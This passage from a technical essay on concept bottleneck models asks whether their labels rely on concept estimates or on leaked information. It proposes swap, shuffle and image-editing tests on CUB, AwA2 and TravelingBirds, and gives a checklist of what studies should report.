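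The standard is probably too easy to meet when only a few concepts are correct. During training, each concept was hidden from the classifier with a probability of 25%. Complete CUB has 112 concepts, so about 28 were hidden at a time, and almost never 80 or more. When a person has corrected only a fifth of the groups, most concepts are hidden, and the classifier's 9.31% accuracy there may be low partly because the input is unfamiliar. Varying the number of hidden concepts from none to all during training would give a fairer standard.

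### Swapping the model's own estimates

A more direct test of reliance replaces one photograph's concept estimates with another's. Let p̂(x) be the model's estimates for photograph x. The experimenter computes h(x, p̂(x′)), the label that x receives with the estimates from x′, and checks whether it differs from the ordinary label h(x, p̂(x)). Both sets of estimates come from the model, so neither contains the 0s and 1s that an edit inserts unless the model is that confident.

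The experimenter can also do the reverse, keeping the estimates of x and replacing the leaked information with that from another photograph or with zero. The table shows the results of these tests on Models A and B, assuming that half of the images have a positive label. Shuffling means taking the value from a randomly chosen image.

| Test | Accuracy of Model A | Accuracy of Model B |
|---|---|---|
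| No change | 90% | 80% |
| Correct edit | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong edit | 0% | 0% |
| Concept estimates shuffled | 50% | 80% |
| Shortcut shuffled | 90% | 50% |
| Shortcut set to zero | 90% | 90% |

Shuffling the estimates reduces Model A's accuracy to chance and leaves all of Model B's labels unchanged. Shuffling the shortcut has the opposite effect. Neither shuffle requires true concept values, except to measure accuracy.

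Setting the shortcut to zero is a weaker test than shuffling it. Zeroing raises Model B's accuracy to 90%, because the concept estimate alone then decides the label. This shows that the concepts could support the predictions, but not that they did so while the shortcut was present. Shuffling keeps the shortcut at its usual strength and removes only its connection to the photograph.

How to do the swap depends on the architecture. In a CEM, the experimenter should exchange only the probabilities, because exchanging the vectors would swap the leaked information too. A photograph of a raven would then keep its own vectors but receive a gull's probabilities. A label of "gull" would mean that the probabilities determined the prediction, and "raven" would mean that the vectors did. On CUB, it makes sense to exchange whole groups of concepts so that no bird receives two wing colours.

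In a scalar CBM with no extra units, swapping all the estimates between two photographs always swaps the labels too, because the label predictor receives nothing else. The useful comparison is therefore between photographs with the same true concept. In the earlier example, a model gives "black wing" a value of 0.80 for every crow and 0.95 for every raven. Both birds have black wings, so if swapping these values changes the label, the model is using information leaked through the exact number.

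Swaps and edits become harder to tell apart as the estimates approach 0 and 1, because replacing 0.02 with 0.98 is almost the same as replacing 0 with 1. The swap is still informative because, unlike a gain, it also covers the photographs the model already classifies correctly.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues did not include a within-range swap or a shuffle of the leaked information in their main experiments on MixCEMs, or in their earlier ones on CEMs and IntCEMs. In the closest experiment, they trained and tested a MixCEM without its residuals. This lowered its ordinary accuracy on a reduced version of incomplete CUB, so the residuals contain useful information. But the label predictor had learned to predict labels without them, so the result does not measure how much a normally trained MixCEM depends on them.

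MixCEMs would be convenient for this test because their residuals are separate from the constant vectors, and because residuals are randomly removed during training, so the model has already been trained on inputs without them. An experimenter could swap residuals between photographs in a trained model and count how many labels change.

### Changing the image

An experimenter can also change a concept in the photograph itself, for example by repainting a raven's black wing white. If the label changes, the model has responded to the wing, but perhaps not through its wing-colour estimate. To find out, the experimenter can keep the repainted image but restore the original estimate. If the old label returns, the change went through the estimate, and if the new label remains, it went through other information in the bottleneck.

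TravelingBirds is a version of CUB with new backgrounds. During training, the background indicates the species, so yellow-headed blackbirds might always appear on aircraft carriers. In the test photographs, they appear somewhere else, such as in a sauna. A model should keep its accuracy if it identifies the species from features of the bird, and lose accuracy if it uses the background.

With incomplete concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that MixCEM was more accurate than the other models on the new backgrounds, with or without edits. When every concept was correct, it led IntCEM by more than ten points. With complete concepts and no edits, several models did better than MixCEM, including the scalar CBM and ProbCBM. After an edit, ProbCBM represents concepts by learned constants. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that constant representations make it harder for a model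 to exploit the background.

The results without edits are relevant to ordinary predictions, but they do not show whether the background affects the label directly or through the concept estimates. If the model learns to predict "yellow head" from an aircraft carrier, for instance, changing the background could change the label even if the label depends entirely on the concept estimates. Recording how much those estimates change, or restoring their original values as in the wing example, would distinguish the two routes.

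### What to report

The table compares the tests by what each explanation predicts.

| Test | If labels rely on concept estimates | If the model only follows edits | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct edits | Accuracy rises where estimates were wrong | Accuracy rises | Large gains, with or without training on edits |
| Wrong edits | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | CEMs tolerate a few; IntCEMs drop sharply |
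| True concepts on noisy images | Depends on the leaked information | Depends on the leaked information | IntCEM loses less than CEM; MixCEM loses least |
| Ordinary accuracy against the concepts-only ceiling | Can exceed it if labels also use other information | Can exceed it | At least 12 points above it on incomplete AwA2 |
| Estimates exchanged within their usual range | Labels often change | Labels stay the same | Not part of the main CEM, IntCEM or MixCEM experiments |
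| Leaked information shuffled | Most labels stay the same | Labels often change | Not part of the main CEM, IntCEM or MixCEM experiments |
| New backgrounds | Labels change only if the estimates do | Labels can change even if the estimates do not | MixCEM beats IntCEM; the route is unknown |

A study that presents a high intervention gain as evidence about how a model predicts should report four things alongside it:

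1. **Ordinary accuracy**, for both labels and concepts, since a poor starting point inflates the gain.
2. **A concepts-only ceiling.** On CUB and AwA2, where every member of a class has the same concept values, one can calculate the ceiling by counting. Classes with identical lists form a group, and the best possible guess is the commonest class in each group. Elsewhere, a flexible classifier trained on the true values gives an estimate, which may be too low.
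3. **Accuracy under edits unlike those in training.** These should include wrong values, small numbers of corrections chosen by people, and corrections on images from another source. The study should also state whether the model's training or the selection of its settings used edits.
4. **At least one test without true-label edits.** Exchanging estimates within their usual range is the most direct choice, with the share of changed labels as the result. Shuffling the leaked information gives a useful comparison.

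The fourth item needs little compute or new code. The encoder runs once per photograph, and each exchange requires only another run of the label predictor, which is a single linear layer in most of these models. The code that performs edits already replaces concept values and recomputes the label, so it would only need to take the new values from another photograph's predictions instead of the annotations.
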